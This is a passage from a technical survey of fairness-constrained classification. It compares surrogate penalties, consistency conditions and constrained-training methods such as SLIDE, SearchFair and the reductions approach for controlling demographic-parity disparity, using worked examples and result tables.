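Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS with a penalty based on each of five surrogates in turn. The groups were men and women in Adult, two age groups in Bank Marketing, and white and African-American defendants in COMPAS. They used 70% of each data set for training, 5% for choosing settings and 25% for testing. For the scaled sigmoid, they tried w = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and kept the value that gave the fairest model on the 5% used for choosing settings.

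They also tested a method called balanced surrogates, which multiplies g by a factor β for members of group b only. The factor is chosen to make the surrogate gap 0 for the current model:

β = (average of g over group a − DDP) / (average of g over group b)

The method first trains a model without a penalty. It then repeatedly trains with the penalty and updates β until β changes by less than 0.01. Each update gives the new value a weight of 0.9 and the old one 0.1, which prevents β from swinging back and forth.

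The table shows the average absolute DDP on the test data, first with the plain surrogate and then with the balanced version.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.281 |
| Linear, r | 0.060 → 0.053 | 0.037 → 0.032 | 0.039 → 0.035 |
| Softplus, log(1 + e^r) | 0.052 → 0.041 | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.039 → 0.036 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 + r) | 0.051 → 0.042 | 0.035 → 0.029 | 0.033 → 0.033 |
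| Sigmoid, σ(r) | 0.033 → 0.037 | 0.021 → 0.024 | 0.034 → 0.031 |
| Scaled sigmoid, σ(w·r) | 0.029 → 0.037 | 0.014 → 0.013 | 0.030 → 0.029 |

All the penalties removed most of the disparity, including those with unbounded surrogates. Among the plain surrogates, the scaled sigmoid had the lowest disparity on every data set. Its advantage over the linear surrogate was clearest on Adult, where the standard deviations were 0.010 and 0.020. They were 0.031 and 0.041 on Bank Marketing and 0.018 and 0.022 on COMPAS, so the differences in disparity on those two data sets could be due to chance.

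On Adult and Bank Marketing, switching from an unbounded surrogate to σ(r) made much more difference than switching from σ(r) to σ(w·r). The scaled version also had an extra setting, w, which the researchers chose for fairness. On COMPAS they based that choice on about 264 people. By the variance formula above, the disparity in a sample of that size can have a standard deviation of up to 0.063, which is larger than any of the differences between surrogates, so the choice of w there may have been close to random.

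On Adult, accuracy fell from 0.838 without a penalty to 0.810 with the linear surrogate and 0.805 with the scaled sigmoid. The corresponding figures were 0.910, 0.892 and 0.889 on Bank Marketing, and 0.666, 0.636 and 0.627 on COMPAS. The scaled sigmoid was fairer but slightly less accurate on all three datasets, so part of its fairness advantage may come from a stronger effective penalty. Comparing the surrogates at equal accuracy would settle this, but the table has only one result per surrogate.

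Balancing reduced the disparity in eight of nine cases with the unbounded surrogates and left it unchanged in the other. With the two bounded surrogates, it increased the disparity in three of six cases, the largest increase being from 0.029 to 0.037 for the scaled sigmoid on Adult. Yao and colleagues suggest that when the gap is already small, closing it completely on the training data does not necessarily make the model fairer on new data, much as driving the training loss to 0 can lead to overfitting. The increases are smaller than the standard deviations, so they may be noise.

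Another possible reason is that the formula for β makes the surrogate disparity correct for one model but can make it wrong for others. With σ(5r), the ten applicants give β = 0.95. Suppose training then finds a model with identical scores in both groups and an average g of 0.5. The exact disparity is 0, but the balanced surrogate disparity is 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the penalty pushes the model away from parity. This error may be worth accepting for an unbounded surrogate with a large gap. With σ(r), the same applicants give β = −0.03. The method does not allow negative values, so it sets β to 1 and stops, leaving the surrogate unchanged.

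Yao and colleagues also balanced the group sizes before training, by dropping members of the larger group or duplicating members of the smaller one. The original ratios were about 2 to 1 in Adult, 20 to 1 in Bank Marketing and 3 to 2 in COMPAS. Both methods made the models fairer with both the linear surrogate and the scaled sigmoid, but sometimes reduced accuracy. Dropping people leaves less training data, and duplicating them encourages overfitting.

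### Scaling by 50

Khatti and colleagues tested sharpness more directly by setting a hard limit on the surrogate and checking whether the actual decisions met it too. They required each group's average of g to be at least δ times the other's. At δ = 0.8, this is the four-fifths rule with averages of g in place of acceptance rates. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 26,048 people from the Adult data set. For the Law School data set, which covers 16,638 law students, they used a linear model with race as the protected attribute.

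Without scaling, limits on the sigmoid surrogate left the actual ratio of acceptance rates far below the target, while limits on the smoothed step brought it almost to the target. With scaling by α = 50, the actual ratio closely matched the target for both surrogates. The published figures are for training data, but the researchers report similar results on test data.

The unscaled sigmoid missed by a wide margin because it could take only a narrow range of values. Both models already converted their output to a probability p, and the surrogate was σ(p − threshold). If the threshold is ½, p − ½ lies between −½ and ½, so the surrogate lies between 0.378 and 0.622. The ratio of two group averages therefore can't fall below 0.378/0.622, or about 0.61, and a target of 0.6 has no effect on any model.

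Even the four-fifths target does little to limit the real disparity. In the Adult training data, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A model that predicted every outcome correctly with complete confidence would have surrogate averages of 0.453 for men and 0.405 for women. The ratio of these averages is 0.89, so the model would meet the target, although the true ratio of its acceptance rates is 0.36.

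The unscaled smoothed step avoids this because it rises from about 0 to about 1 between −½ and ½, where it nearly equals the predicted probability. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows that average probabilities can be badly wrong in the worst case, but they seem to have been a fair guide to the decisions on these two data sets.

The surrogate matched the real disparity very closely in the models trained for the four-fifths rule. On Law School, the model met the requirement with a margin of 0.0124 measured by the surrogate and 0.0127 measured by its decisions. On Adult, both margins were 0 to three decimal places. Accuracy was 90.1% on Law School and 81.4% on Adult. Law School is an easy test, however, since accepting everyone gives perfect parity and an accuracy of 89.1%. Adult is harder because the true outcomes are so unequal, and rejecting everyone gives an accuracy of 75.6%.

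Khatti and colleagues report that scaling did not make training harder. This need not contradict the warnings about shrinking gradients, because they applied α to probabilities, whereas the w in the earlier examples multiplies raw scores. Near the threshold, a change of 1 in the raw score changes the probability by only about ¼, so α = 50 is about as sharp there as w = 12.5, which is within the range that Yao and colleagues searched. Further from the threshold, the slope shrinks more slowly than it would with w = 12.5, because probabilities cannot go beyond 0 and 1. At a raw score of 1, the probability is 0.731, and the slope of σ(50(p − ½)) with respect to the raw score is about 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻²⁰ for σ(50r).

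The training method probably helped too. Khatti and colleagues used sequential quadratic programming, which replaces the constraint at each step with a linear approximation and looks for a parameter change that satisfies it. When the constraint's gradient is small, satisfying it requires a larger change, whereas a penalty with a small gradient would have little effect on the parameters. They also computed each gradient from all the training data, so it included everyone who was near the threshold at that step.

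Sharpness did not prevent training in these experiments, but they cover only two data sets and mainly compare no scaling with α = 50, so they do not show how much higher α could go before training fails. The smoothed step was also slower on Adult, where 500 passes through the data took an average of 380 minutes on a laptop, compared with 217 for the sigmoid and 149 for the covariance. On Law School, which used a smaller linear model, all three took about 11 minutes.

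## When does minimising the surrogate lead to the right decisions?

A signed surrogate penalty leads to the right decisions if the loss and the surrogate have suitable slopes at a score of 0. This assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each kind of person any score. The surrogate can be very inaccurate away from 0. Even the linear surrogate meets this condition, although it can miss a large disparity completely. The decisions are right in the sense that they are best for a given λ, but they may still leave a large disparity.

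### Consistency in ordinary classification

Suppose people with features x have a positive outcome with probability η(x). To make as few errors as possible, a model should accept them if η(x) is above ½. A loss is Fisher consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Whether a convex loss is consistent depends only on its slopes at a score of 0. The logistic loss has a slope of −½ there for a positive outcome and ½ for a negative one, so its expected slope is −½η + ½(1 − η) = ½ − η. If η is above ½, the expected loss is still falling at 0, so the best score is positive and the model accepts. Calibration makes this quantitative by bounding how far the error rate is above its minimum, given how far the average loss is above its own. With the logistic loss, an average loss within 0.005 of its minimum guarantees an error rate within 0.1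 of its minimum.

### The best decisions under a fairness penalty

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out which decisions minimise an exact objective with a signed fairness penalty. The objective is the cost of wrong decisions minus λ times the cost of the errors that would result from using the decisions to guess people's groups. For demographic parity, the best classifier accepts a person if

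η(x) − α − λ(η̄(x) − ᾱ) > 0

- η(x) is the probability that someone with features x has a positive outcome.
- η̄(x) is the probability that they belong to group a.
- α is the cost of wrongly accepting someone, and 1 − α is the cost of wrongly rejecting them. At α = 0.5 the two errors cost the same.
- ᾱ is the corresponding cost in guessing the group. To penalise the difference in acceptance rates, ᾱ must equal group a's share of the population, π_A.

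The rule comes from comparing the loss from rejecting someone, (1 − α)η − λ(1 − ᾱ)η̄, with the loss from accepting them, α(1 − η) − λᾱ(1 − η̄). The left-hand side of the rule is the first loss minus the second.

With α = 0.5, ᾱ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, a model without the penalty accepts a person with η = 0.6 and η̄ = 0.8, because 0.6 is above 0.5. The penalty subtracts 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.18, which lowers the adjusted probability to 0.42, so the right decision is to reject them. For someone with η = 0.4 and η̄ = 0.2, the adjusted probability is 0.58, so the right decision changes from rejecting to accepting. If the groups are of equal size, this λ makes the objective half the error rate plus 0.15 times the DDP, apart from a constant. Lowering the DDP by 0.1 therefore justifies an error rate up to 0.03 higher.

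The adjustment depends on how common a person's features are in group a, whichever group the person is in. A member of group b with η̄ = 0.8 needs a probability above 0.68 to be accepted, just like a member of group a with the same features. If the group label is an input to the model, the rule reduces to one threshold per group, which at λ = 0.6 is 0.8 for group a and 0.2 for group b.

For equality of opportunity, the penalty multiplies the probability instead of subtracting from it. The best classifier accepts a person if

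η(x) · [1 − (λ/π)(η̄₊(x) − ᾱ)] > α

where π is the share of people with positive outcomes, η̄₊(x) is the probability of belonging to group a for someone with features x and a positive outcome, and ᾱ is now group a's share of those with positive outcomes. With π = 0.5, λ = 0.3, ᾱ = 0.5 and η̄₊ = 0.8, the factor is 0.82, and a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.492.

The same rules apply to ratios of acceptance rates, but with different values of ᾱ, which Song and colleagues list. For demographic parity with equal-sized groups and a target ratio of 0.8, as in the four-fifths rule, ᾱ is 0.56 instead of 0.5.

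Menon and Williamson also turn the rule into a training method that needs no surrogate for the disparity. A developer fits one ordinary logistic regression to estimate η and another to estimate η̄, then combines the estimates with the formula. Changing λ requires no retraining. On a set of German credit records, grouped into people over 25 and everyone else, the method was generally competitive with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, and made fewer errors at the higher levels of fairness. The method depends on good estimates of both probabilities.

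### Three conditions on the slopes

Song and colleagues asked when training on a surrogate leads to the decisions in this rule. Their training objective is the average loss minus λ times the average of a fairness surrogate, which can be a different function for each group. Write ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ for the slopes of the loss at a score of 0 for people with positive and negative outcomes. Write s_a and s_b for the slopes of the fairness surrogate there for groups a and b. For demographic parity, the conditions are:

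| Name used here | Condition | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | ℓ₊ < ℓ₋ | Gives positive scores to the people the rule accepts, and not to those it rejects |
| Exchange rate | ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ = s_a − s_b | Gives group membership the weight λ relative to the outcome |
| Position | α·ℓ₊ + (1 − α)·ℓ₋ = λ·[ᾱ·s_a + (1 − ᾱ)·s_b] | Makes a person with η = α and η̄ = ᾱ exactly borderline |

They come from the expected slope of the objective at a score of 0, which for a given kind of person is

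η·ℓ₊ + (1 − η)·ℓ₋ − λ·[η̄·s_a + (1 − η̄)·s_b]

Under the position condition, this equals (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)(η − α) − λ(s_a − s_b)(η̄ − ᾱ). With the exchange-rate condition, it becomes (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) times the left-hand side of the optimal rule. The direction condition makes ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ negative, so the objective is falling at 0 for exactly the people the rule accepts. Because the objective is convex, their best scores are positive.

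Unlike the conditions on direction and position, the exchange-rate condition has no counterpart in ordinary classification, and it is easy to break by accident. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) has slopes of −1 and 1 at a score of 0, a gap of −2, while the linear penalty below has a gap of −1. Training with both at λ = 0.6 therefore gives the decisions that are right for λ = 0.3. The person with η = 0.6 and η̄ = 0.8 then has an adjusted probability of 0.51, and the model wrongly accepts them. Halving the loss or doubling the penalty corrects this. The mistake matters little to a developer who tunes λ by checking the exact disparity, since the search will end at a λ twice as large.

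The logistic loss with a linear penalty meets all three conditions. In this notation the linear surrogate is (π_A − 1)·f(x) for group a and π_A·f(x) for group b, which makes the penalty λ times the covariance between group membership and score. The slopes are ℓ₊ = −½, ℓ₋ = ½, s_a = π_A − 1 and s_b = π_A. With α = ½ and ᾱ = π_A:

- Direction: −½ is less than ½.
- Exchange rate: −½ − ½ = −1, and (π_A − 1) − π_A = −1.
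- Position: the left side is −¼ + ¼ = 0, and the right side is λ·[π_A(π_A − 1) + (1 − π_A)π_A] = 0.

When the two kinds of error count unequally, the loss needs different weights for positive and negative outcomes. At α = 0.2, where a wrong rejection counts four times as much as a wrong acceptance, the left side of the position condition is 0.2 × (−½) + 0.8 × ½ = 0.3 instead of 0. Multiplying the loss by 0.8 for positive outcomes and 0.2 for negative ones brings the left side back to 0. This weighting also halves the gap between the loss's slopes, so the penalty must be halved too.

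Song and colleagues prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient if the losses and surrogates are convex and each person's expected objective is strictly convex and has a lower bound. With a linear penalty and logistic loss, the lower bound requires λ to be below λ_max. The theorem does not cover the sigmoid and other bounded surrogates because they are not convex. The conditions for equality of opportunity are slightly different, but the linear penalty can meet them too.

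The conditions are necessary if the losses are to lead to the right decision for every combination of η and η̄ in the range the theorem covers. A particular population may contain only a few of these combinations, and a pair of losses that violates the conditions can still lead to the right decision for all of them. Song and colleagues give an example with two kinds of people.

### A bound for imperfect training

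In practice, training never reaches the exact minimum, so we need to know how much a small shortfall can affect decisions. As shown earlier, with the logistic loss and a linear penalty, a person's expected training objective at score t is log(1 + e^t) − S·t, where S = η − λ(η̄ − π_A) is the adjusted probability. The best score satisfies σ(t) = S. For S = 0.42, it is log(0.42/0.58), or about −0.32.

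At the best score, the objective is −S·log S − (1 − S)·log(1 − S). Among scores that give the wrong decision, the objective is lowest as the score approaches 0, where it is log 2. With ε = |S − ½|, a wrong decision therefore raises the training objective by at least

ψ(ε) = (½ + ε)·log(1 + 2ε) + (½ − ε)·log(1 − 2ε)

This is the calibration function, and it is at least 2ε². The same wrong decision raises the exact objective by ε. Wrongly accepting the person with S = 0.42 raises the exact objective by 0.08 and the training objective by at least 0.0129.

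Now average over everyone. Let E be the excess risk, the amount by which the exact objective is above its minimum, and let E_s be the same amount for the training objective. Because ψ is convex, its average is at least its value at the average, so E_s ≥ ψ(E) ≥ 2E², and

E ≤ √(E_s/2)

If the training objective is within 0.02 of its minimum, the exact objective is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of its own minimum. To guarantee 0.05 instead, the training objective must be within 0.005. Song and colleagues prove a simpler bound for equality of opportunity when costs are equal and the hinge loss is scaled to meet the exchange-rate condition. The bound is E ≤ E_s, where E is the exact objective's gap from its minimum and E_s is the training objective's gap from its own.

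The bound is much less informative about the disparity itself, because two models with almost the same exact objective can have very different disparities. Suppose that λ = 0.6, the groups are equal in size, and 30% of group a have features that occur only in that group and an adjusted probability of 0.51. The right decision is to accept them. Rejecting them all would lower the DDP by 0.3 but raise the exact objective by only 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015.

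### Simulations and credit records

Song and colleagues' simulations support the theory under favourable conditions. The first simulation, described earlier for its results on λ_max, used demographic parity, logistic loss and a linear penalty. The researchers started with α = 0.5, ᾱ = π_A = 0.514 and λ = 0.6, then varied α, ᾱ and λ one at a time. They trained on 20,000 people at each setting and repeated this 20 times. Excess risk was lowest at the starting values and rose steadily as any of the three moved away from its starting value.

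The model's two inputs were the true values of η and η̄, which no developer has. The optimal rule is linear in these two quantities, so the linear model could represent it exactly. This setup separates the effect of the objective from the difficulty of estimating probabilities, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the model cannot represent the best decisions.

A second simulation covered equality of opportunity, with exponential loss and a model that took the group label as an input. The single feature was centred on 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 2 in one and 1 in the other. Excess risk was again lowest at the reference values α = 0.5, ᾱ = 0.5 and λ = 0.3.

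The study of 150,000 credit records described earlier is closer to practice. It defined late payers as borrowers who fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years, and 6.7% did. The model used age only to compute the penalty during training. Each model trained on 120,000 records and was tested on the other 30,000, in five rounds, so that every record was tested once. When both kinds of error counted equally, a classifier trained with the hinge loss detected none of the late payers. The researchers therefore weighted a missed late payer four times as heavily as a false alarm, and the model then detected 36% of late payers.

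At λ = 0.9, the gap in detection between borrowers under 25 and everyone else was only 0.0015, and the average cost was 0.0399, compared with 0.0401 without a penalty. Flagging nobody would cost 0.053. Logistic regression gave a similar result, with a gap of 0.0051 at λ of about 0.4, and its cost rose noticeably at higher λ. The two λ values may differ mostly because the penalty trades off against the two losses at different rates. A cost-weighted logistic loss has half the slope gap of a cost-weighted hinge loss, so the same linear penalty would have about twice the effect.

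The estimated gap of 0.0015 is imprecise. The published shares imply that only about 217 of the late payers were under 25, so the detection rate for this group has a standard error of about 0.03. Song and colleagues also chose λ = 0.9 using the same predictions they used to measure the gap. The drop from 0.127 without a penalty is still large compared with this uncertainty, but there are too few data to distinguish a true gap of 0.0015 from one of 0.03.

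The positive outcome here is late payment, so the penalty equalises the share of late payers the model catches. It does not equalise how often the model flags young borrowers who would have paid on time, which matters more to someone applying for a loan.

### Why the linear surrogate can pass the test and still fail

The ten applicants have a linear surrogate disparity of 0 but an exact disparity of 0.6. This seems to contradict a theorem that a linear penalty leads to the right decisions.

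To see why it doesn't, let each applicant stand for a tenth of a large population. Suppose the features reveal the group and the scores are correct, so the probability of a positive outcome is 0.73 for people with a score of 1 and 0.27 for those with a score of −1. With α = ᾱ = ½, the optimal rule subtracts λ/2 from each probability in group a and adds λ/2 to each in group b. No adjusted probability crosses ½ until λ reaches 0.46. For any smaller λ, the exact objective puts too little weight on the disparity to justify changing any decision, so the right decisions are those of the model without a penalty, with a DDP of 0.6.

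The theorem covers even less than that, because the two applicants with extreme scores lower λ_max to 0.036. Above λ_max, the training objective has no minimum. In an unrestricted model, the extreme scores would still move away from 0 in the right direction, and the other eight applicants would get the right decisions. This isn't guaranteed in a model with shared weights, because the weights that push one score to an extreme also change everyone else's.

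The result also depends on using a signed penalty. As noted earlier, an absolute penalty on the linear disparity, or a hard limit of 0 on it, would leave the ten applicants' scores unchanged.

Even with the signed penalty, training a restricted model can lead to the wrong decisions. Suppose the developer can only add the same shift t to every score. Once λ exceeds 0.46, the exact objective is lower at a shift just above 1, where the DDP is −0.2, than at t = 0. But the linear disparity is 0 at every shift, so the penalty has no effect and training stays at t = 0 for every λ.

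The theorem also does not determine which λ reaches a chosen disparity. For the ten applicants, the DDP of the right decisions jumps from 0.6 just below λ = 0.46 to −1 just above it, where the rule rejects all of group a and accepts all of group b. Parity is possible only at λ = 0.46, where eight applicants are exactly borderline and any decision about them is optimal. The model could reach parity there by accepting a quarter of the borderline people in group a at random and none of those in group b. Menon and Williamson allow such random decisions in their result that every required level of fairness has a matching λ.

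Such jumps are less of a problem when probabilities vary continuously, because then almost nobody is exactly borderline. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) makes this kind of assumption to derive the best classifier for any disparity limit above 0. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives all the best classifiers under a limit on |DDP|, and shows that the unconstrained classifier needs no adjustment if it already meets the limit.

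The size of the adjustment has to come from the data. In *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021), a separate minimisation gives one number, and each group's threshold moves by that number divided by twice the group's share of the population. If one of two groups makes up 10% of the population, its threshold moves nine times as far as the other group's.

### Consistency under a limit: SLIDE

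A developer who must keep the exact disparity below a limit needs a guarantee about the disparity itself. *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) calls a method fairness-consistent if the chance that the trained model's disparity exceeds the limit by more than any fixed margin goes to 0 as the data grow. The paper points out that the hinge function, a consistent replacement for the 0–1 loss, need not be a consistent replacement for the step function in a fairness limit.

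Their own surrogate is 0 for negative scores, rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between the scores 0 and τ, and stays at 1 after that:

g(r) = min(1, max(0, r/τ))

The surrogate differs from the step only for scores between 0 and τ. Its disparity is therefore within M·τ of the exact disparity, where M depends on how densely people's scores cluster just above the threshold. Making τ smaller as the data grow closes the gap. Kim and colleagues show that τ can shrink as slowly as √(log n / n) without weakening the guarantee for demographic parity. Ignoring constants, that gives a τ of about 0.03 for 10,000 people and 0.004 for a million.

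This guarantee also applies to models of limited complexity, but M depends on the trained model, so nobody can know before training that it will be small. The researchers suggest estimating M after training from the people close to the threshold. If the estimated M·τ is more than, for example, 10% of the disparity, the developer should discard the model and use another method. On the data sets they analysed, M·τ stayed below 10% of the disparity.

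The guarantee can also take a lot of data to become useful. For deep networks, the bounds on excess loss and excess disparity both shrink roughly as n^(−ζ/(2ζ + d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features, and ζ measures how smooth the best scoring function is. With ten features and ζ = 2, halving the bounds takes about 128 times as much data.

SLIDE is non-convex and flat almost everywhere. With τ = 0.25, it gives the ten applicants a disparity of exactly 0.6, but its gradient is zero for all of them. Kim and colleagues report that gradient descent still worked well. They trained networks with one hidden layer from several random starting points, tuned λ to reach a target accuracy, and kept the fairest model. The table gives the absolute DDP on test data, averaged over three random splits.

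| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | Law School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Linear | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Hinge | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| SLIDE | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

SLIDE had the lowest disparity on all three data sets, although the hinge model was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on Adult. The first two rows differ by 0.013 on Bank Marketing. Because the covariance is a constant multiple of the linear disparity, this difference must come from tuning, chance or the 0.7 percentage point difference in accuracy. SLIDE's lead over the hinge function on the same data was much smaller, at 0.002, so it is less convincing than its lead on Adult and Law School. Starting SLIDE from the hinge solution instead of random weights gave higher disparities on all three data sets, between 0.010 and 0.016.

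## How can the real disparity be controlled while training on a surrogate?

The exact disparity has no useful gradient, but a developer can compute it for a trained model by counting decisions. Some methods therefore train the model on a surrogate and use the count to set the strength of the penalty. Others put a hard limit on a surrogate that follows the decisions closely, or leave training unchanged and adjust the decision thresholds afterwards. These methods can bring the disparity close to a chosen level on the training data, but keeping it there for new people requires an extra margin.

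### Searching for the right weight

SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues, looks for the penalty weight λ at which the exact disparity is zero. Its training objective is

average loss + λ · (signed surrogate disparity) + β · (sum of squared weights)

where the surrogate disparity is convex and the last term is ordinary weight decay. The search has four steps:

1. Train a model with λ = 0 and count its decisions. If the DDP is positive, use the hinge upper bound on the DDP as the surrogate disparity, which pushes the model towards group b. If the DDP is negative, use the corresponding bound that pushes towards group a.
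2. Train a model with λ = 1 and check that its DDP has the opposite sign.
3. Train a model with λ halfway between the two values. Keep the half of the interval whose ends have DDPs of opposite sign, and repeat.
4. After ten halvings, return the model at whichever end has the smaller absolute DDP.

This takes twelve training runs and narrows λ down to an interval of about 0.001.

The search relies on a theorem that the DDP changes continuously with λ, so if the DDP is positive at one λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere in between. Weight decay makes the objective strongly convex, so each λ has a single best model, and a small change in λ changes that model and everyone's scores only slightly. If scores are spread continuously over the population and almost nobody is exactly at the threshold, few people cross it. The theorem also assumes that the surrogate disparity is bounded,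 which is true for a linear classifier with bounded features.

The theorem applies to the whole population. On a data set, the DDP still changes in jumps. If each group has 500 people, changing one decision moves it by 0.002, so the search gets close to zero but may not reach it.

In the comparison on six data sets described earlier, SearchFair's disparities on test data were always very close to zero. Only the proxy-Lagrangian method, described below, matched them. Achieving such low disparities reduced accuracy only slightly on CelebA and the Dutch census records. On Adult, every model with a low DDP gave almost everyone the same prediction. This is consistent with the continuity theorem, which doesn't guarantee accuracy.

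Bendekgey and Sudderth object that training may collapse before the DDP crosses zero. SearchFair at least detects this. If the two signs in step 2 are the same, the developer has to try other values of λ or another surrogate. The hinge bounds can't cause a collapse, because they never fall below −1.

A crossing can be missing even without a collapse. Suppose a developer can only add a shift t to the scores of the ten applicants, and the prediction loss is lowest at t = 0. The hinge upper bound is 2.2 at every shift between −2 and 2, because raising t increases group a's part of the bound by as much as it reduces group b's, and it is higher outside that range. Every λ therefore gives the model at t = 0, which has a DDP of 0.6.

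Bendekgey and Sudderth also object that neural networks lack the convexity the theorem needs. Without it, a small increase in λ can lead training to a very different model, and the DDP can jump past zero. SearchFair can handle photographs if the developer replaces the network with a convex kernel classifier, but this greatly reduced accuracy in their experiments.

### A surrogate for the model and a count for the weight

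Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, adjust λ during training instead of between training runs. They start from the Lagrangian, which for an upper limit ε on the DDP is

average loss + λ · (DDP − ε)

Training becomes a game with two players. One chooses the model to make this expression small, and the other chooses λ to make it large. The second player should raise λ when the DDP is above the limit and lower it when the DDP is below. In its simplest form, with step size η, the update is

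λ ← max(0, λ + η · (DDP − ε))

Updating λ requires only the value of the DDP, which can be found by counting decisions, whereas updating the model requires a slope. The proxy-Lagrangian method therefore uses a surrogate to update the model and the exact DDP to update λ. If the limit is 0.1 and the DDP is 0.6, λ rises by 0.5η per step, however small the surrogate disparity is. A second weight enforces the limit when the disparity favours the other group.

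Because the two players now have different objectives, the λ player must meet a stricter standard than doing as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. It must also have nothing to gain from any rule of the form "whenever you chose this weight, choose that one instead". Cotter and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that the models it produces nearly satisfy the exact limits on average.

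The result is an average over models because the game may not settle on a single model. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the choice is among the three models from the earlier comparison of penalties and constraints, with disparities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and losses of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20. When λ is below 1/6, the first model is best, but its disparity exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 1/6, the third model is best and is well within the limit, so λ falls again, and the game alternates between these two models forever.

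A randomised classifier solves this by drawing a model at random for each decision. If it uses the first and third models equally often, its expected disparity is 0.3 and its expected loss is 0.15. The only single model within the limit has a loss of 0.20, so randomising also lowers the expected loss. But two identical applicants can receive different decisions, and half of all decisions come from a model with a disparity of 0.6.

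Running the game for thousands of rounds would produce a mixture of thousands of models. Cotter and colleagues prove that m + 1 models are always enough for m constraints, so an upper and a lower limit on the DDP need at most three models. This is because choosing how often to use each model is a linear program with m constraints, plus the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and such a program has a best solution with at most m + 1 nonzero probabilities.

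The guarantee assumes that each model update comes within a fixed distance of the best possible model. No one can ensure this for a neural network, which developers train in practice with stochastic gradient descent. The surrogate still determines the direction of each update, so in the example with a single shift, the hinge surrogate would leave the model at t = 0 while λ kept rising.

### Reduction to weighted classification

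*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar game but turns each model update into an ordinary classification problem. For a fixed λ, the error rate plus λ · DDP is a sum of separate losses, one for each person. Suppose the groups are equal in size and a wrong decision has a loss of 1. At λ = 0.2, accepting someone then adds 0.4 to their loss if they are in group a and subtracts 0.4 if they are in group b.

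For a member of group a with a positive outcome, acceptance costs 0.4 and rejection costs 1. The learner can treat this person as a training example with the label "accept" and a weight of 0.6, the difference between the two costs. The table gives the label and weight for each kind of person.

| Group and true outcome | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| a, positive | accept, 0.6 | reject, 0.2 |
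| a, negative | reject, 1.4 | reject, 2.2 |
| b, positive | accept, 1.4 | accept, 2.2 |
| b, negative | reject, 0.6 | accept, 0.2 |

At λ = 0.2, these are the same weights as in Bendekgey and Sudderth's log-sigmoid difference. At λ = 0.6, two of that method's weights would be negative, and training could in theory collapse. The reductions approach instead switches the label and keeps the weight positive, as Bendekgey and Sudderth point out.

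The full algorithm trains a classifier on these weighted examples, counts its decisions and multiplies up the weight of every limit the classifier violates. The total weight on the limits has a fixed maximum. It then trains the next classifier. The algorithm stops once neither player could gain more than a small tolerance by changing strategy, and returns a randomised classifier that draws from all the models trained so far.

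If the learner finds the lowest weighted error each time, this classifier has nearly the lowest training error of any mixture of models that stays within the limits. The method works with any learner that accepts weights, including decision trees, and the finished classifier does not need the group label. However, minimising a weighted count of errors is hard for the same reasons as minimising an unweighted one, so in practice the learner uses a logistic or hinge loss. This surrogate replaces only the 0–1 loss, for which convex surrogates work well.

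A randomised classifier is also awkward to deploy. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on making fairness carry over to new data when some groups are small, notes that the algorithm has to store every intermediate model. When there are few constraints, a developer can instead try a grid of values for λ and keep the best single model, which is more practical for large networks.

Agarwal and colleagues' method limits how far each group's acceptance rate can be from the overall rate, so the difference between two groups can exceed the bound. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, warns that in the AIF360 toolkit's version the difference can be up to twice the bound. If the two groups are equal in size, the overall rate is halfway between theirs, so a bound of 0.05 allows a difference of 0.10. If one group makes up 5% of the data, the overall rate is almost the same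 as the larger group's, and the same bound allows a difference of only about 0.053.

The approach doesn't cover criteria that compare people who received the same decision, such as the false discovery rate. Celis and colleagues cover these with the fixed limits on each group's rate described earlier, solving a series of problems with different limits. A limit of 0.1 on the false discovery rate means wrong acceptances must be at most 0.1 times all acceptances, which is a linear condition on the decisions. However, their method needs an estimate of the data's distribution, and Bendekgey and Sudderth note that its simple Gaussian model would describe images or text poorly.

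### Hard constraints and penalties compared

If a surrogate is sharp enough, limiting it also limits the exact disparity, without a search for λ. Khatti and colleagues found that limits on their scaled surrogates closely matched the resulting ratios of acceptance rates. They also compared these hard limits with a penalty on the squared surrogate disparity. Their penalty term has a factor of 1/λ, so a smaller λ in their paper corresponds to a larger λ here.

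On the Law School data, the disparity did not always fall as the penalty became stronger. On both Law School and Adult, disparity varied so irregularly with the penalty weight that reaching a chosen level would take a lot of tuning. With hard limits, the disparity fell steadily as the limit tightened, and accuracy dropped less than with the penalty.

Increasing the penalty weight λ should never increase the surrogate disparity if training finds the best model each time. Suppose model A is best at λ = 1 and model B is best at λ = 2. Replacing A with B cannot lower the objective at λ = 1 or raise it at λ = 2. The two objectives differ only in the penalty weight, so B's surrogate disparity cannot be larger than A's. If the measured disparity rises, either training did not find the best model, or the exact disparity has risen while the surrogate has not. Khatti and colleagues favour the first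 explanation, because the optimisation problem becomes harder as the penalty weight grows.

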